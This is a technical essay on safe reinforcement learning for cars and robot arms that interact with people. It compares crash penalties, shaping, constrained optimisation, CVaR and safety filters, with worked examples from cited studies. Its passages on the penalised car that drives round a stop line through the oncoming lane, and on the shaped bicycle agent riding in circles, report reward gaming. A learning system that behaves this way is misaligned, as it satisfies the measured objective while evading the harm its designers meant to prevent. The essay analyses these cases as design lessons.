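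A penalty can also lead the car to probe more gently. Suppose it can nudge more slowly, which adds 2 seconds to the merge but cuts the crash risk to a tenth of what it was. The table gives the total loss for each choice in seconds, including the penalty.

| Penalty for a crash | Quick nudge | Slow nudge | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.9 | 8.6 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 12.4 | 9.0 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 36.4 | 11.4 | 10 |

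With a penalty of 2,000 seconds, the car switches to the slow nudge without being told to. Supporters of pricing hope for this behaviour, but it depends on the car having an accurate estimate of each nudge's crash risk. If it estimates the quick nudge's risk at a tenth of its true value, it will keep choosing that nudge until the penalty reaches 12,000 seconds.

### Why shaping theory does not cover safety penalties

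Designers often add rewards for a different purpose, to help the agent learn faster. This is called reward shaping. For example, a robot that earns a reward only at its destination may wander for a long time before it gets there, so the designer adds small rewards for heading the right way.

Shaping can go wrong if the extra rewards become more attractive than the task. Klassen's (2016) slides on shaping theory describe a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

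Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might be higher for states nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the extra reward

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

A bicycle that rides in a circle now loses on the way out whatever it gained on the way in. Over a run of $N$ steps, the terms in between cancel:

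$$\sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^{t} F(s_t, s_{t+1}) = \gamma^{N}\Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0)$$

As the run gets longer, the first term on the right shrinks to zero if $\gamma$ is below 1. The rest depends only on where the agent started, which its actions can't change. The extra reward therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the best action stays the best. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves a converse, that any extra reward of a different form may change the best policy unless the designer knows more about the task. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2011) shows that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the learner different initial estimates of how good each action is.

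A safety penalty has the opposite purpose. Without one, the best policy in the merging example is to nudge every time, and the penalty is meant to change that. A potential-based penalty couldn't. Suppose the potential is the gap to the next car in metres and there is no discounting. The car loses 2 points when a nudge narrows the gap from 3 metres to 1, but it regains them when it backs off, so the whole probe carries no net penalty.

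The penalty changes the car's objective, so the shaping theorem can't show that a designer has chosen it well. Knox and colleagues therefore recommend separating the outcomes that matter from hints about how to achieve them. Of 19 publications on learning to drive that they reviewed, 13 mixed in hints such as a reward for staying near the centre of the lane.

### Choosing the size of the penalty

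Designers have often set the penalty far too low. Knox and colleagues tested published reward functions by comparing three drives. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second it reaches its destination, and in the third it crashes halfway there. If $G$ is the total reward for a drive, the designer can find the probability $p$ of success at which driving and staying parked are equally good:

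$$G(\text{parked}) = p\,G(\text{success}) + (1-p)\,G(\text{crash})$$

The 1,200-second threshold comes from the same kind of comparison. Knox and colleagues could make it for nine reward functions, one of them written for a racing video game. Seven gave a higher total to crashing halfway than to staying parked. Even under the strictest of the nine, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17 would earn more by driving than by staying parked. All eight research teams that described how they chose their rewards had adjusted them by trial and error until the car drove well enough.

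Penalties in some recent work are still modest. The cars that Sisask and colleagues trained earn 0.25 points for each waypoint they reach. A collision at speed $v$, in metres per second, costs them

$$C(1 + 0.1v)$$

where $C$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that differs from car to car. At 10 metres per second, a collision therefore costs at most 2 points, the same as eight waypoints, or about 40 seconds of driving. Cars with $C$ of at least 0.5 also lose whatever they would have earned in the rest of the run. The researchers varied $C$ on purpose, to fill the roads with different kinds of driver. Some avoid collisions at all costs, and others largely ignore them.

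A high penalty can stop a beginner from learning, which gives designers a reason to keep penalties low. Suppose an untrained car crashes in one merge out of 50, even when it merges into a clear gap. With a penalty of 2.1 million seconds, it loses an average of 42,000 seconds per merge, so it scores better by waiting on the slip road for 11 hours. The car then freezes and never gets the practice that would make merging safe. A skilled car that crashes once in ten million merges would lose only 0.2 seconds per merge with the same penalty. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that can already drive, or with a small penalty that is raised to its true value as the car improves.

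In tests on the driving simulator CARLA, the cars that Sisask and colleagues trained also got stuck, in 17 per cent of scenarios. Some had pulled out to pass another vehicle and met oncoming traffic, and neither vehicle moved again after both braked in time to avoid a collision.

Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried to replace guesswork with a formula. They consider tasks that end either safely or unsafely, and they call a policy safe if it makes an unsafe ending as unlikely as possible. Their penalty is

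$$\bar{R} = \min\left\{R_{\min},\ (R_{\min} - R_{\max})\frac{D}{C}\right\}$$

where $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest rewards for a single step. $D$ is the longest time that any policy takes on average to finish. $C$, which has nothing to do with the $C$ in the collision penalty above, measures control. It is small when the agent's choices make little difference to the probability of a safe ending. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty must be, and this matters for probing, because a single nudge usually changes the risk of a crash very little.

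The merging example can be treated as one choice between nudging and waiting, with a loss of one point per second. The longest average merge is then 10 seconds and the difference in crash risk is 0.003, so the formula gives a penalty of about 3,300. Any penalty above 1,200 is enough here, so the formula is better read as a cautious estimate, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues present their figure as the exact threshold.

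Their agent doesn't need to know $D$ or $C$. It estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest total rewards it expects, and updates the estimate as it learns. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal among hazards, it failed much less often than an agent without this penalty and two agents with separate limits on cost. It also collected less reward. The method covers only failures that end the task, so it can't penalize a probe that frightens someone but lets the encounter continue. It also treats all the failures it covers as equally bad, so it can't distinguish breaking a vase from hitting a baby, which is the paper's own example.

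Delayed harm is harder still to price. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, consider states from which failure is certain but has not happened yet, such as a car going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. If failure always follows within $H$ steps, and the agent loses $K$ on every step after it, the best policy avoids such states when

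$$K > \frac{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H}} - r_{\max}$$

Here $r_{\min}$ and $r_{\max}$ are again the limits on the reward for one step. With rewards between 0 and 1, steps of a tenth of a second and $\gamma = 0.95$, $K$ must exceed 1.8 if failure comes within 2 seconds, 12 if it comes within 5 seconds, and about 23 trillion if it comes within one minute. No usable penalty would deter this agent from probing a commuter who becomes more aggressive after a month of probes. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result, which isn't true of human drivers.

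### Penalties for coming close

A sparse penalty applies only after harm has happened. It is simple, but a learner seldom experiences it. In the merging example, the car would make 333 nudges on average for each crash. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a sparse penalty also lets a drive with several near-collisions score as well as a careful one. A dense penalty grows as danger approaches. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists several kinds, including penalties for having little time left before a collision and for letting a pedestrian into a buffer zone around the car.

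A recent example comes from Haque, Sutjipto and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-aware Skill Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Environments*. Their robot arm pushes a moving cube to a target, or lifts a bar off a moving conveyor, while avoiding obstacles. The penalty at step $t$ is

$$r_t = -\beta \sum_i \frac{\mathbf{1}\left[d(x_t^i) < d_{\min}\right]}{d(x_t^i) + \epsilon}$$

The sum runs over points $x^i$ on the tool at the end of the arm, and $d$ is the distance from each point to the nearest obstacle. The bracket equals 1 if the point is inside the safety margin $d_{\min}$ and 0 otherwise. $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and the small number $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If $\beta$ is 1 and both points are inside the margin, a point 10 centimetres from an obstacle adds about 10 to the penalty and a point 1 centimetre away adds about 100.

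The full method also rewards movements away from obstacles and steers exploration towards regions known to be safe. In 100 simulated runs, it succeeded 89 per cent of the time with the cube and 98 per cent with the bar, with collision rates of 5 and 1 per cent. Without the two distance-based rewards, the collision rates rose to 12 and 7 per cent. On a real robot, the full method had one collision in ten runs and the version without those rewards had three, but ten runs are too few to say much about the difference. Haque and colleagues state that their rewards "do not provide formal safety guarantees". Because the penalty for a collision is finite, the robot will still risk one if the reward for the task is large enough.

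One of the methods compared shows how a robot arm can freeze. The arm stayed away from the crowded part of the conveyor and so avoided most collision penalties. In ten runs on the real robot, it never removed a bar and still collided twice.

The obstacles in these experiments were objects. Around people, a penalty for closeness could favour the wrong probe. Suppose a car applies this formula ten times a second with $\beta = 1$. A slow nudge that stays half a metre from the next car for 2 seconds incurs a total penalty of 40 points, while a swerve to within a quarter of a metre for half a second incurs 20. The swerve gets the smaller penalty because it is shorter, although it is more likely to startle the driver. The designer would have to add a penalty for speed or sudden movement.

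A learner may also avoid the penalty without avoiding the danger. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red stop line, but the line covered only the lane entering the junction. In about 16 per cent of the 110 red-light violations the researchers inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane. Similarly, a car penalised only for its own collisions has no reason to avoid a probing nudge that makes a driver brake in front of a van.

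### A robot arm that has to touch a hand

Sometimes a robot can't do its job without touching someone. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to pick up small objects, such as screws, from a person's open palm. The robot doesn't touch the hand to learn about the person, but the work tests whether a penalty can teach a robot to make necessary contact gently.

The reward has four parts. The robot gets 500 points for reaching the object, and until then it loses points in proportion to its distance from the hand. The second part, a safety term, depends on the force of contact, and Mulkana and colleagues set the limit on safe force at 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag. The third is meant to discourage jerky movements, and the fourth encourages large steps far from the hand and small ones close to it.

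They write the safety term as a reward for forces below the limit and a penalty for forces above it. Both formulas simplify to $50 - F$, where $F$ is the force in newtons. With the weight of 2 that they chose for this term, the robot's score for touching the hand is approximately

$$500 + 2(50 - F)$$

A touch of 10 newtons scores 580 points, one of 50 newtons scores 500 and one of 60 newtons scores 480. The score falls at the same rate above the 50-newton limit as below it, and stays positive up to 300 newtons. Hitting the hand hard therefore scores more than failing to reach it. The robot learns to be gentle only because a gentle touch earns the same 500 points and loses fewer for force.

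The penalty worked well in simulation. A robot rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52 per cent of attempts. Adding the safety term with a weight of 1 cut this to 13 per cent. Doubling the weight made the robot too cautious, but also adding the other two terms fixed this, and violations fell to 0.2 per cent. Mulkana and colleagues compared the result with two methods that set a separate limit on harm. One, SAC-Lagrangian, raises its own penalty while the robot exceeds the limit.

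| Method | Successful attempts | Attempts above 50 newtons |
|---|---|---|
| ContactRL | 87.17% | 0.20% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 55.60% | 0.20% |
| Constrained Policy Optimization | 33.33% | 2.41% |

On this task, penalizing harm in the reward was as safe as the safer of the two alternatives and succeeded more often. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because Mulkana and colleagues picked their reward weights after trying five versions. The simulated hand was also a flat plate that didn't flinch as a real hand might.

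When Mulkana and colleagues moved from simulation to real people, they used a safety filter alongside the penalty, because they had found in simulation that random variation in the robot's actions could still make it unsafe. The filter slows the arm whenever its kinetic energy would exceed 0.30 joules. For a moving mass of 0.93 kilograms, this is a speed limit of about 0.8 metres per second.

Twelve people then took part in 360 handovers, with five objects in two positions. The force stayed below 10 newtons every time, and below 7 newtons in 95 per cent of trials. Since the filter was on throughout, these trials can't show how safe the learned policy would have been without it. The researchers had also told the participants to be careful, and some moved their hands slightly to make up for the robot's errors. In a separate test of the arm's accuracy, only half of its reaches ended within a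 centimetre of the target.

### Paying less for information

A designer can also discourage dangerous probes by reducing the reward for what they reveal. Chen, Hsu and Lee (2018), in *Guided Exploration of Human Intentions for Human-Robot Interaction*, did this with the help of a careful driver. Their robot car wants to know whether another driver is aggressive or conservative. It scores each of its possible actions $u_R$ by

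$$r(u_R) + \beta\, p(x, u_R)\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert b_{t+1} - b_t \rVert_1$$

plus the value it expects from later steps. The first term is the ordinary reward for driving. The last factor measures how far the action is likely to shift the car's belief, by adding up the changes in the probability of each kind of driver. The nudge in the first numerical example, which told attentive drivers from distracted ones, would score 0.70 on this measure. $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus for information, and $p$ is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that shrinks the bonus for actions the careful driver seldom took.

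Chen and colleagues calculate the multiplier from $n$, the number of times the careful driver took that action in that situation:

$$p = \frac{0.05 + n}{5.05 + n}$$

An action that the driver never took gets a multiplier of about 0.01, so the car has almost no incentive to try it to gain information. The multiplier rises to 0.50 after five demonstrations and 0.80 after twenty. The formula doesn't account for how often the driver was in the same situation and chose something else. If she edged forward 20 times and held back 980 times, the multiplier for edging forward would still be 0.80.

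The data came from ten licensed drivers aged 22 to 30 in a driving simulator. Each drove eight times as an aggressive driver and eight times as a conservative one, which gave 160 sequences. One of the experimenters provided the demonstrations by driving the robot car carefully. The participants said they felt unsafe when the robot car changed lanes very close to them. However, the table of multipliers puts all distances under 5 metres in one category, so it doesn't distinguish a close lane change from a very close one.

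Chen and colleagues then simulated six scenarios 200 times each, covering lane changes, intersections and merges. They counted near misses, in which the cars would have collided within a second if neither had changed speed. In three scenarios, the robot car started far away or moving slowly, so it had room to probe safely. In those scenarios, all the planners had near-miss rates below 0.02, and the cars that probed reached their goals sooner than a car that didn't.

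In the other three scenarios, the robot car started at high speed and close to the other car. With the full bonus for information, it pushed in and had many near misses. At the intersection, its near-miss rate was higher than the 0.35 that a 1972 study estimated for everyday traffic from films of an urban junction. With the reduced bonus, the car usually waited for the other driver to go first, and its rate was much lower in all three scenarios, but it took longer to find out what kind of driver it faced. None of the simulations ended in a collision.

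This is the most direct evidence that changing the reward can make a car probe when it is safe and hold back otherwise. But the simulated drivers followed the same model of human reactions that the robot car used for planning, a weakness that Hu and Fisac's simulations shared. The multiplier also applies only to the information bonus, so a car that gains enough time by pushing in will still push in, even if the careful driver never did.

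More recent work uses human demonstrations to restrain a learner's driving as a whole. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), simulated cars practised by self-play on 100 maps and then drove among cars that followed a simple program. They collided in 34.6 per cent of tests without any human data, 22.4 per cent with half an hour of it and 25.5 per cent with three hours. Practice on 10,000 maps without human data lowered the rate to 9.0 per cent, so varied experience helped more than a few demonstrations did.

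Chen and colleagues also prove that their car's policy is close to the best possible in all but a limited number of steps. The proof requires a larger bonus than the original method, which used no demonstrations. It multiplies $\beta$ by $1/\varphi$, where $\varphi$ is the smallest multiplier for any action. An action that the careful driver never took has a multiplier of 0.0099, so $\beta$ becomes about 101 times larger. The table shows the bonus as a multiple of the bonus in the original method.

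| Times the careful driver took the action | Bonus with the original $\beta$ | Bonus with the $\beta$ in the proof |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 51 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 81 |

With the larger $\beta$, the car gets the full original bonus even for probes that the careful driver never made. It still prefers the probes she made, but if none of those is available, it has as much reason to try a dangerous one as before the demonstrations. In their experiments, Chen and colleagues instead tried a range of values for $\beta$ and kept the one that worked best for the car without demonstrations. The low near-miss rates were therefore measured on a car with a reduced bonus, while the proof is about a car whose bonus is never smaller than the original.

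## The case for forbidding harm: constraints and safety filters

A learner that is only penalized for harm will still take a dangerous action if it expects to gain enough by it. Some engineers want the limit on harm to be separate from the reward, so that no amount of saved time can justify exceeding it. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) take the strictest version of this position in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*. They consider systems in which a catastrophic failure is never acceptable, and they require its probability to be exactly zero.

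A limit is also easier to debate than a penalty. A regulator can ask the public whether one crash in a million merges is acceptable, but few people could say whether a learning algorithm should lose 5,000 points or 50,000 for a crash. Nangue Tasse and colleagues are right that a limit gives the designer one more number to choose, but that number refers directly to crashes.

### A limit on average harm

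The standard way to write such a limit is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. To the usual states, actions and rewards, it adds a cost $c(s, a)$, which measures harm separately from reward, and a limit $d$ on the total cost. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, the learner looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

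$$\max_{\pi} J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J(\pi)$ is the expected total reward and $J_c(\pi)$ is the expected total cost.

Suppose the designer of the merging car allows 0.001 expected crashes per merge. A nudge causes a crash with probability 0.003, so a car that nudges at a fraction $p$ of its merges has a crash rate of $0.003p$. This meets the limit if $p$ is at most one third. The best policy under this constraint is to nudge at a random third of merges and wait at the rest. The average merge then takes 8.8 seconds.

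Because the limit applies to the average, the car can offset a dangerous nudge at one merge by waiting at two others. Each driver it does nudge is in as much danger as she would be with no limit. Oh and colleagues object to constrained Markov decision processes (CMDPs) because a policy can stay within its limit and still cause a rare catastrophe.

Most learning algorithms can't handle a separate limit directly, so engineers usually convert it into a penalty that adjusts itself. The Lagrangian method subtracts the excess cost from the reward, multiplied by a number $\lambda$ called the Lagrange multiplier:

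$$\mathcal{L}(\pi, \lambda) = J(\pi) - \lambda\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)$$

The learner changes its policy to increase $\mathcal{L}$. After each round of experience, the algorithm compares the measured cost with the limit and updates the multiplier, which can't fall below zero:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\left\{0,\ \lambda + \alpha\left(J_c(\pi) - d\right)\right\}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the step size. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the multiplier "a learned price of constraint violation".

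In the merging example, the right penalty is the 1,200-second threshold, at which nudging and waiting are equally good. The car can then mix them in whatever proportion meets the limit. The two approaches are therefore more similar than they sound. An engineer who penalizes harm chooses the penalty and accepts the resulting crash rate, while an engineer who uses a CMDP chooses the crash rate and the algorithm searches for the penalty.

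### Why training breaks the limit

If the multiplier starts at zero, the algorithm can find the right penalty only by causing harm. Suppose the merging car learns in rounds of 1,000 merges, with $\alpha = 250{,}000$ and a limit of one expected crash per round. In each round, the car nudges at every merge if the multiplier is below 1,200 and waits at every merge if it is above.

| Round | Multiplier at the start | What the car does | Expected crashes |
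|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Nudges | 3 |
| 2 | 500 | Nudges | 3 |
| 3 | 1,000 | Nudges | 3 |
| 4 | 1,500 | Waits | 0 |
| 5 | 1,250 | Waits | 0 |
| 6 | 1,000 | Nudges | 3 |

The car can expect nine crashes over the first three rounds, but the limit allows only three. After that, it nudges in one round out of three, so its long-run average meets the limit, although the expected number of crashes in each nudging round is still three times the limit.

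Smaller steps would reduce the swings but lead to more crashes at the start. With $\alpha$ a tenth as large, the car would nudge for 24 rounds and cause an average of 72 crashes before the multiplier reached 1,200. A designer could instead start the multiplier at 10,000. With the original step size, the car would then wait 36 rounds before its first nudge, which would delay learning but avoid those early crashes. About one time in twenty, 1,000 nudges produce no crashes by chance, and the algorithm then lowers the penalty for a crash.

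Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to how the multiplier is updated. It adds up past violations, which makes it what control engineers call an integral controller, and such controllers respond late. PID control, a common remedy, adds a term for the present violation and another for how fast it is changing. Zhang and colleagues' method also estimates how much the cost is drifting for other reasons, such as changes in the policy, and corrects for the drift.

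They measured the share of training that each version spent over the limit in two simulated tasks, CarPush and RacecarGoal. The figures here are for PPO, a widely used learning algorithm.

| How the multiplier changes | CarPush | RacecarGoal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Lagrangian | 68% | 81% |
| PID | 62% | 72% |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 42% | 47% |

Their method did best but still exceeded the limit for more than 40 per cent of training. They also tested finished policies on a simulated swimming robot. Depending on the learning algorithm, these exceeded the limit 12 or 14 per cent of the time with the new method and 28 or 38 per cent with PID.

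Part of the improvement came from loosening the limit at the start. The method first sets the limit to the learner's current cost, then tightens it smoothly towards $d$. This is a sensible way to avoid sharp swings in a simulator, but a robot that learned from real people this way would be allowed to do the most harm early in training, before it understood them well.

### Limits on each encounter and on the worst cases

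A stricter approach applies the limit in every state, so that safe behaviour in one place can't offset danger in another. In the merging example, a nudge carries a crash risk of $0.01q$ when the car believes the driver is distracted with probability $q$. If that risk may never exceed 0.001, the car can nudge only when $q$ is at most 0.1. In the original example $q$ is 0.3, so the car must wait for every driver instead of nudging a third of them.

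This is harder to train, because each state needs its own multiplier. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a neural network to supply the multipliers, and reports that such networks worsen the swings between too little penalty and too much. To counter this, it adds a penalty proportional to the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately, while the multipliers are still adjusting.

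A chance constraint limits the probability of failure directly. Hu, Isele and colleagues (2023), in *Active Uncertainty Reduction for Safe and Efficient Interaction Planning*, write it as

$$P\left(x \notin \mathcal{F}\right) \ge 1 - \delta$$

where $\mathcal{F}$ is the failure set, meaning all the situations that must not occur, such as two cars overlapping, and $\delta$ is the risk the designer will tolerate. The period it covers matters a great deal. A planner that allowed a 0.001 risk at each tenth of a second could run up a risk of nearly 10 per cent over ten seconds, if the risks were independent.

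Chance constraints also ignore how bad a failure is. Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, takes this into account by averaging the harm over the worst few per cent of cases. For a harm $C$ and a fraction $\eta$ of worst cases, the definition is

$$\text{CVaR}_{\eta}(C) = \min_{z}\left\{ z + \frac{1}{\eta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\max(C - z, 0)\right] \right\}$$

The best $z$ is the level of harm at which the worst cases begin, and the second term adds the average amount by which they exceed it. For example, one probe might cause a bump one time in a hundred, while another might cause a crash ten times as bad one time in a thousand.

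| Probe | Expected harm | Probability of contact | CVaR, worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks a bump | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Risks a crash | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |

A limit on expected harm treats the two probes alike. A chance constraint with $\delta = 0.001$ forbids the bump and permits the crash, while a CVaR limit of 5 does the reverse. The designer has to choose carefully the fraction of worst cases that CVaR averages over, because at 1 per cent both probes have a CVaR of 1. Two planners published in 2026 probe drivers under a CVaR limit.

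Both kinds of limit rely on the robot's estimates of what people will do. Hu and colleagues point out that a plan with a low predicted probability of failure can still fail when the other driver does something unlikely. If the reaction model gives too little probability to a driver who accelerates in response to a nudge, the calculated risk will be too low, and the robot will exceed its limit while calculating that it is within it.

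### Filters that check every action

A safety filter, also called a shield, requires only a list of possible reactions, not their probabilities. Before the robot carries out an action, the filter checks whether any of those reactions could make failure unavoidable. If so, it substitutes a backup action.

The check has to look beyond the failure set, because failure can be certain before it happens. Engineers therefore define a safe set $\Omega$. It contains only situations from which the robot's backup policy $\pi_s$ can avoid failure indefinitely, whatever the other agents do within their assumed limits. If the learner proposes the action $\tilde{u}_R$, the robot does

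$$u_R = \begin{cases} \tilde{u}_R & \text{if every possible reaction keeps the next state in } \Omega \\ \pi_s(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A robot that starts inside $\Omega$ will then stay there, whatever actions the learner proposes. This guarantee is much stronger than a CMDP's and holds from the start of training, but it depends entirely on the assumed limits being right.

In the merging example, the backup action is to retreat into the original lane. Suppose the other car is approaching from behind at a closing speed $v$, and a retreat takes $T$ seconds. If its driver may also accelerate at up to $a$, the filter should allow a nudge only when the gap is at least

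$$vT + \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2$$

With a closing speed of 8 metres per second and 2 seconds to retreat, the car needs a gap of 16 metres if the driver holds her speed. If she might accelerate at 3 metres per second squared, it needs 22 metres.

| Closing speed | Gap needed if she holds her speed | Gap needed if she may accelerate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | 16 m | 22 m |
| 4 m/s | 8 m | 14 m |
| 1 m/s | 2 m | 8 m |

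These distances do not depend on whether the driver is attentive. With 16 metres to spare, the car can test a driver who is staring at her phone and still get out of her way, so the probe no longer endangers the inattentive drivers it is meant to detect. But in slow, dense traffic (the last row), three quarters of the required 8-metre gap is there only because the driver might accelerate. A car that waits for that much space in a traffic jam may never merge, which is the freezing robot problem again.

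Like a penalty, a filter covers only the harms its designers list, so it won't guard against a crash involving the van behind the driver unless they include that crash in the failure set.

The simplest of the three common types of filter predicts what would happen if the robot took the proposed action and then switched to its backup policy. The filter allows the action if the robot would end up in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. Stopping is a good fallback among pillars and walls but a poor one halfway into a lane of moving traffic.

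Another method uses a control barrier function, a number $h(x)$ that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For every possible reaction, the robot must choose an action that satisfies

$$h(x_{t+1}) \ge (1 - \kappa)\,h(x_t)$$

where $\kappa$ is between 0 and 1. The safety margin may therefore shrink by no more than a fixed fraction at each step. Suppose the merging car treats 22 metres as its minimum gap, so that $h$ is the gap minus 22, and that $\kappa = 0.1$ with steps of a tenth of a second. At a gap of 30 metres, the margin is 8 metres and may shrink by 0.8 in the next step, which allows a closing speed of 8 metres per second. At 26 metres, it allows only 4. The car has to ease off as it nears the limit, where a simple switch would let it carry on at full speed and then retreat abruptly. But there is no general recipe for finding a valid $h$, and the functions that engineers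 construct by hand often rule out many safe situations.

Reachability analysis calculates the largest possible safe set. It treats the encounter as a game in which the robot tries to avoid failure and the other agent tries to cause it:

$$V(x) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max_{u_R}\min_{u_H} V(x') \right\}$$

Here $g(x)$ is the current safety margin, which is negative in the failure set, and $x'$ is the next situation. $V(x)$ is the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as well as possible while its opponent does as much damage as possible. The safe set contains every situation where $V(x)$ is at least zero. This is the largest possible safe set, so the filter interferes as little as possible. However, calculating $V(x)$ exactly becomes impractical beyond about six variables.

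### The Deception Game

A filter that allows for every possible reaction doesn't use what the robot has learned about the person. Suppose a robot car detects someone crossing the road who might be on foot or on a Segway, a two-wheeled electric vehicle. A pedestrian can move along the crossing at up to 2 metres per second in either direction, and a Segway rider at up to 8 metres per second in one direction only. If the filter always allows for a Segway, the car will give far too much room to someone who is clearly on foot. If the filter assumes whichever is more likely, the car may hit a Segway rider.

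In *Deception Game*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) look for a middle course. They combine the physical situation $x$ and the robot's belief $b$ into a single state $z = (x, b)$, and calculate safety over both. The robot can then account for what it will learn during the next few seconds, as well as where everyone will be.

Their method rests on what they call the inference hypothesis, which assumes that nobody acts wholly out of character. Each hidden state $\phi$, here the type of person, comes with a set $\mathcal{U}_\phi(x)$ of movements that such a person could make. The robot prepares only for the types to which it gives a probability of at least $\epsilon$:

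$$\hat{\mathcal{U}}(z) = \bigcup_{\phi:\ b(\phi) \ge \epsilon} \mathcal{U}_\phi(x)$$

With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a car that gives the Segway a probability of 0.05 stops preparing for sudden movements at 8 metres per second. If the probability climbs back to 0.2, the car prepares for those movements again, and the calculation allows for this in advance.

The benefit is a guaranteed warning. Suppose each tenth of a second of suspicious movement doubles the odds that the person is on a Segway. The probability then rises from 0.05 to 0.10, 0.17 and 0.30, passing the threshold after three steps, or 0.3 seconds. Under the inference hypothesis, the person moves no faster than a pedestrian's 2 metres per second during that time, and so covers at most 0.6 metres. A filter without learning would have to allow for 2.4 metres. The car can therefore drive closer, as long as it can still react once the warning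 comes.

To find the situations from which this is possible, Hu and colleagues solve an extended version of the reachability equation, shown here without random disturbances:

$$V(z) = \min\left\{ g(x),\ \max\left\{ \ell(x),\ \max_{u_R}\ \min_{u_H \in \hat{\mathcal{U}}(z)} V(z') \right\}\right\}$$

The new term $\ell(x)$ is at least zero once the robot has reached its destination. If $V(z)$ is at least zero, the robot can get there safely whatever the person does, provided the inference hypothesis holds.

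The method is named after the opponent in this game, who can hide her type until revealing it does the most damage. The robot can respond by forcing her to reveal it earlier. In one simulated encounter, the person alternated between movements typical of a pedestrian and of a Segway rider. The car deliberately swerved left, so that she could keep threatening it only by moving in a direction that a Segway rider couldn't. Having identified her as a pedestrian, the car turned right and passed safely in front of her. It had no reward for gathering information and probed only because doing so was part of the safest way through. This result is the best support that work on filters offers to advocates of probing.

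Hu and colleagues compared four policies in 1,000 random trials of a simplified version of the crossing. The optimistic policy assumed the most likely type. The contingency policy dropped types below the threshold but did not account for how its belief might change. The robust policy always prepared for both types. In half of the comparison, the simulated person obeyed the inference hypothesis with $\epsilon = 0.2$. In the other half, she also made movements typical of a type that the car gave a probability as low as 0.05.

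| Policy | Failures, hypothesis holds | Average time | Failures, hypothesis broken | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% | 4.54 s |
| Contingency | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% | 5.13 s |
| Robust | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% | 6.26 s |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% | 4.81 s |

When the person's behavior fit the hypothesis, the Deception Game policy was as safe as the robust one and about a quarter faster. When it didn't, the policy failed in 33 of 1,000 trials, hardly better than the contingency policy. The robust policy took about a second and a half longer per crossing, but it protected against mistakes in the car's beliefs. That delay may be reasonable on a real road, where nobody can check the hypothesis for each passer-by.

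Even the zeros are uncertain, because a car with a true failure rate of 0.3 per cent, the crash rate of the nudge in the merging example, would get through 1,000 trials without a failure about one time in twenty. The main reason to believe the zeros is the proof behind them, which applies only to people who behave as it assumes.

The full version of the problem has 18 variables, too many for an exact solution, so Hu and colleagues trained neural networks to approximate one. The Deception Game policy now failed in 5.7 per cent of trials against a hostile person who obeyed the hypothesis and 36.4 per cent against one who broke it. The approximate robust policy wasn't safe either, with failure rates of 22.3 and 8.1 per cent respectively, and in most trials it didn't finish within ten seconds.

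Few pedestrians are trying to cause a collision, so the results for a person who walked towards a goal with some random error may be a better guide. In those trials, the Deception Game policy failed 0.5 per cent of the time and the robust policy 5.2 per cent. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the approximate version has no theoretical guarantee and that the designer must choose $\epsilon$ with care. This choice brings probability back into a method that was supposed to do without it, because instead of setting an acceptable crash rate, the designer must decide how unlikely a type of person has to be before the car can ignore her.

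### Probes that set off the filter

A safety filter and a probing planner can work against each other. The planner edges towards another car to gain information, and the filter intervenes when the car gets too close. The intervention is usually sudden, such as hard braking, and may startle the other driver more than the probe would have.

Hu, Isele and colleagues demonstrated the conflict with one-tenth-scale cars. The robot car tried to overtake another car that would make way once the robot came close enough. A planner that used the filter but did not probe kept the robot car behind, so it never learned that the other car would let it pass. A planner that probed without accounting for the filter overtook aggressively and triggered last-moment emergency interventions. A planner that probed and also predicted when the filter would intervene did best. Each planner was run only once, so the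 demonstration illustrates the conflict but does not measure it.

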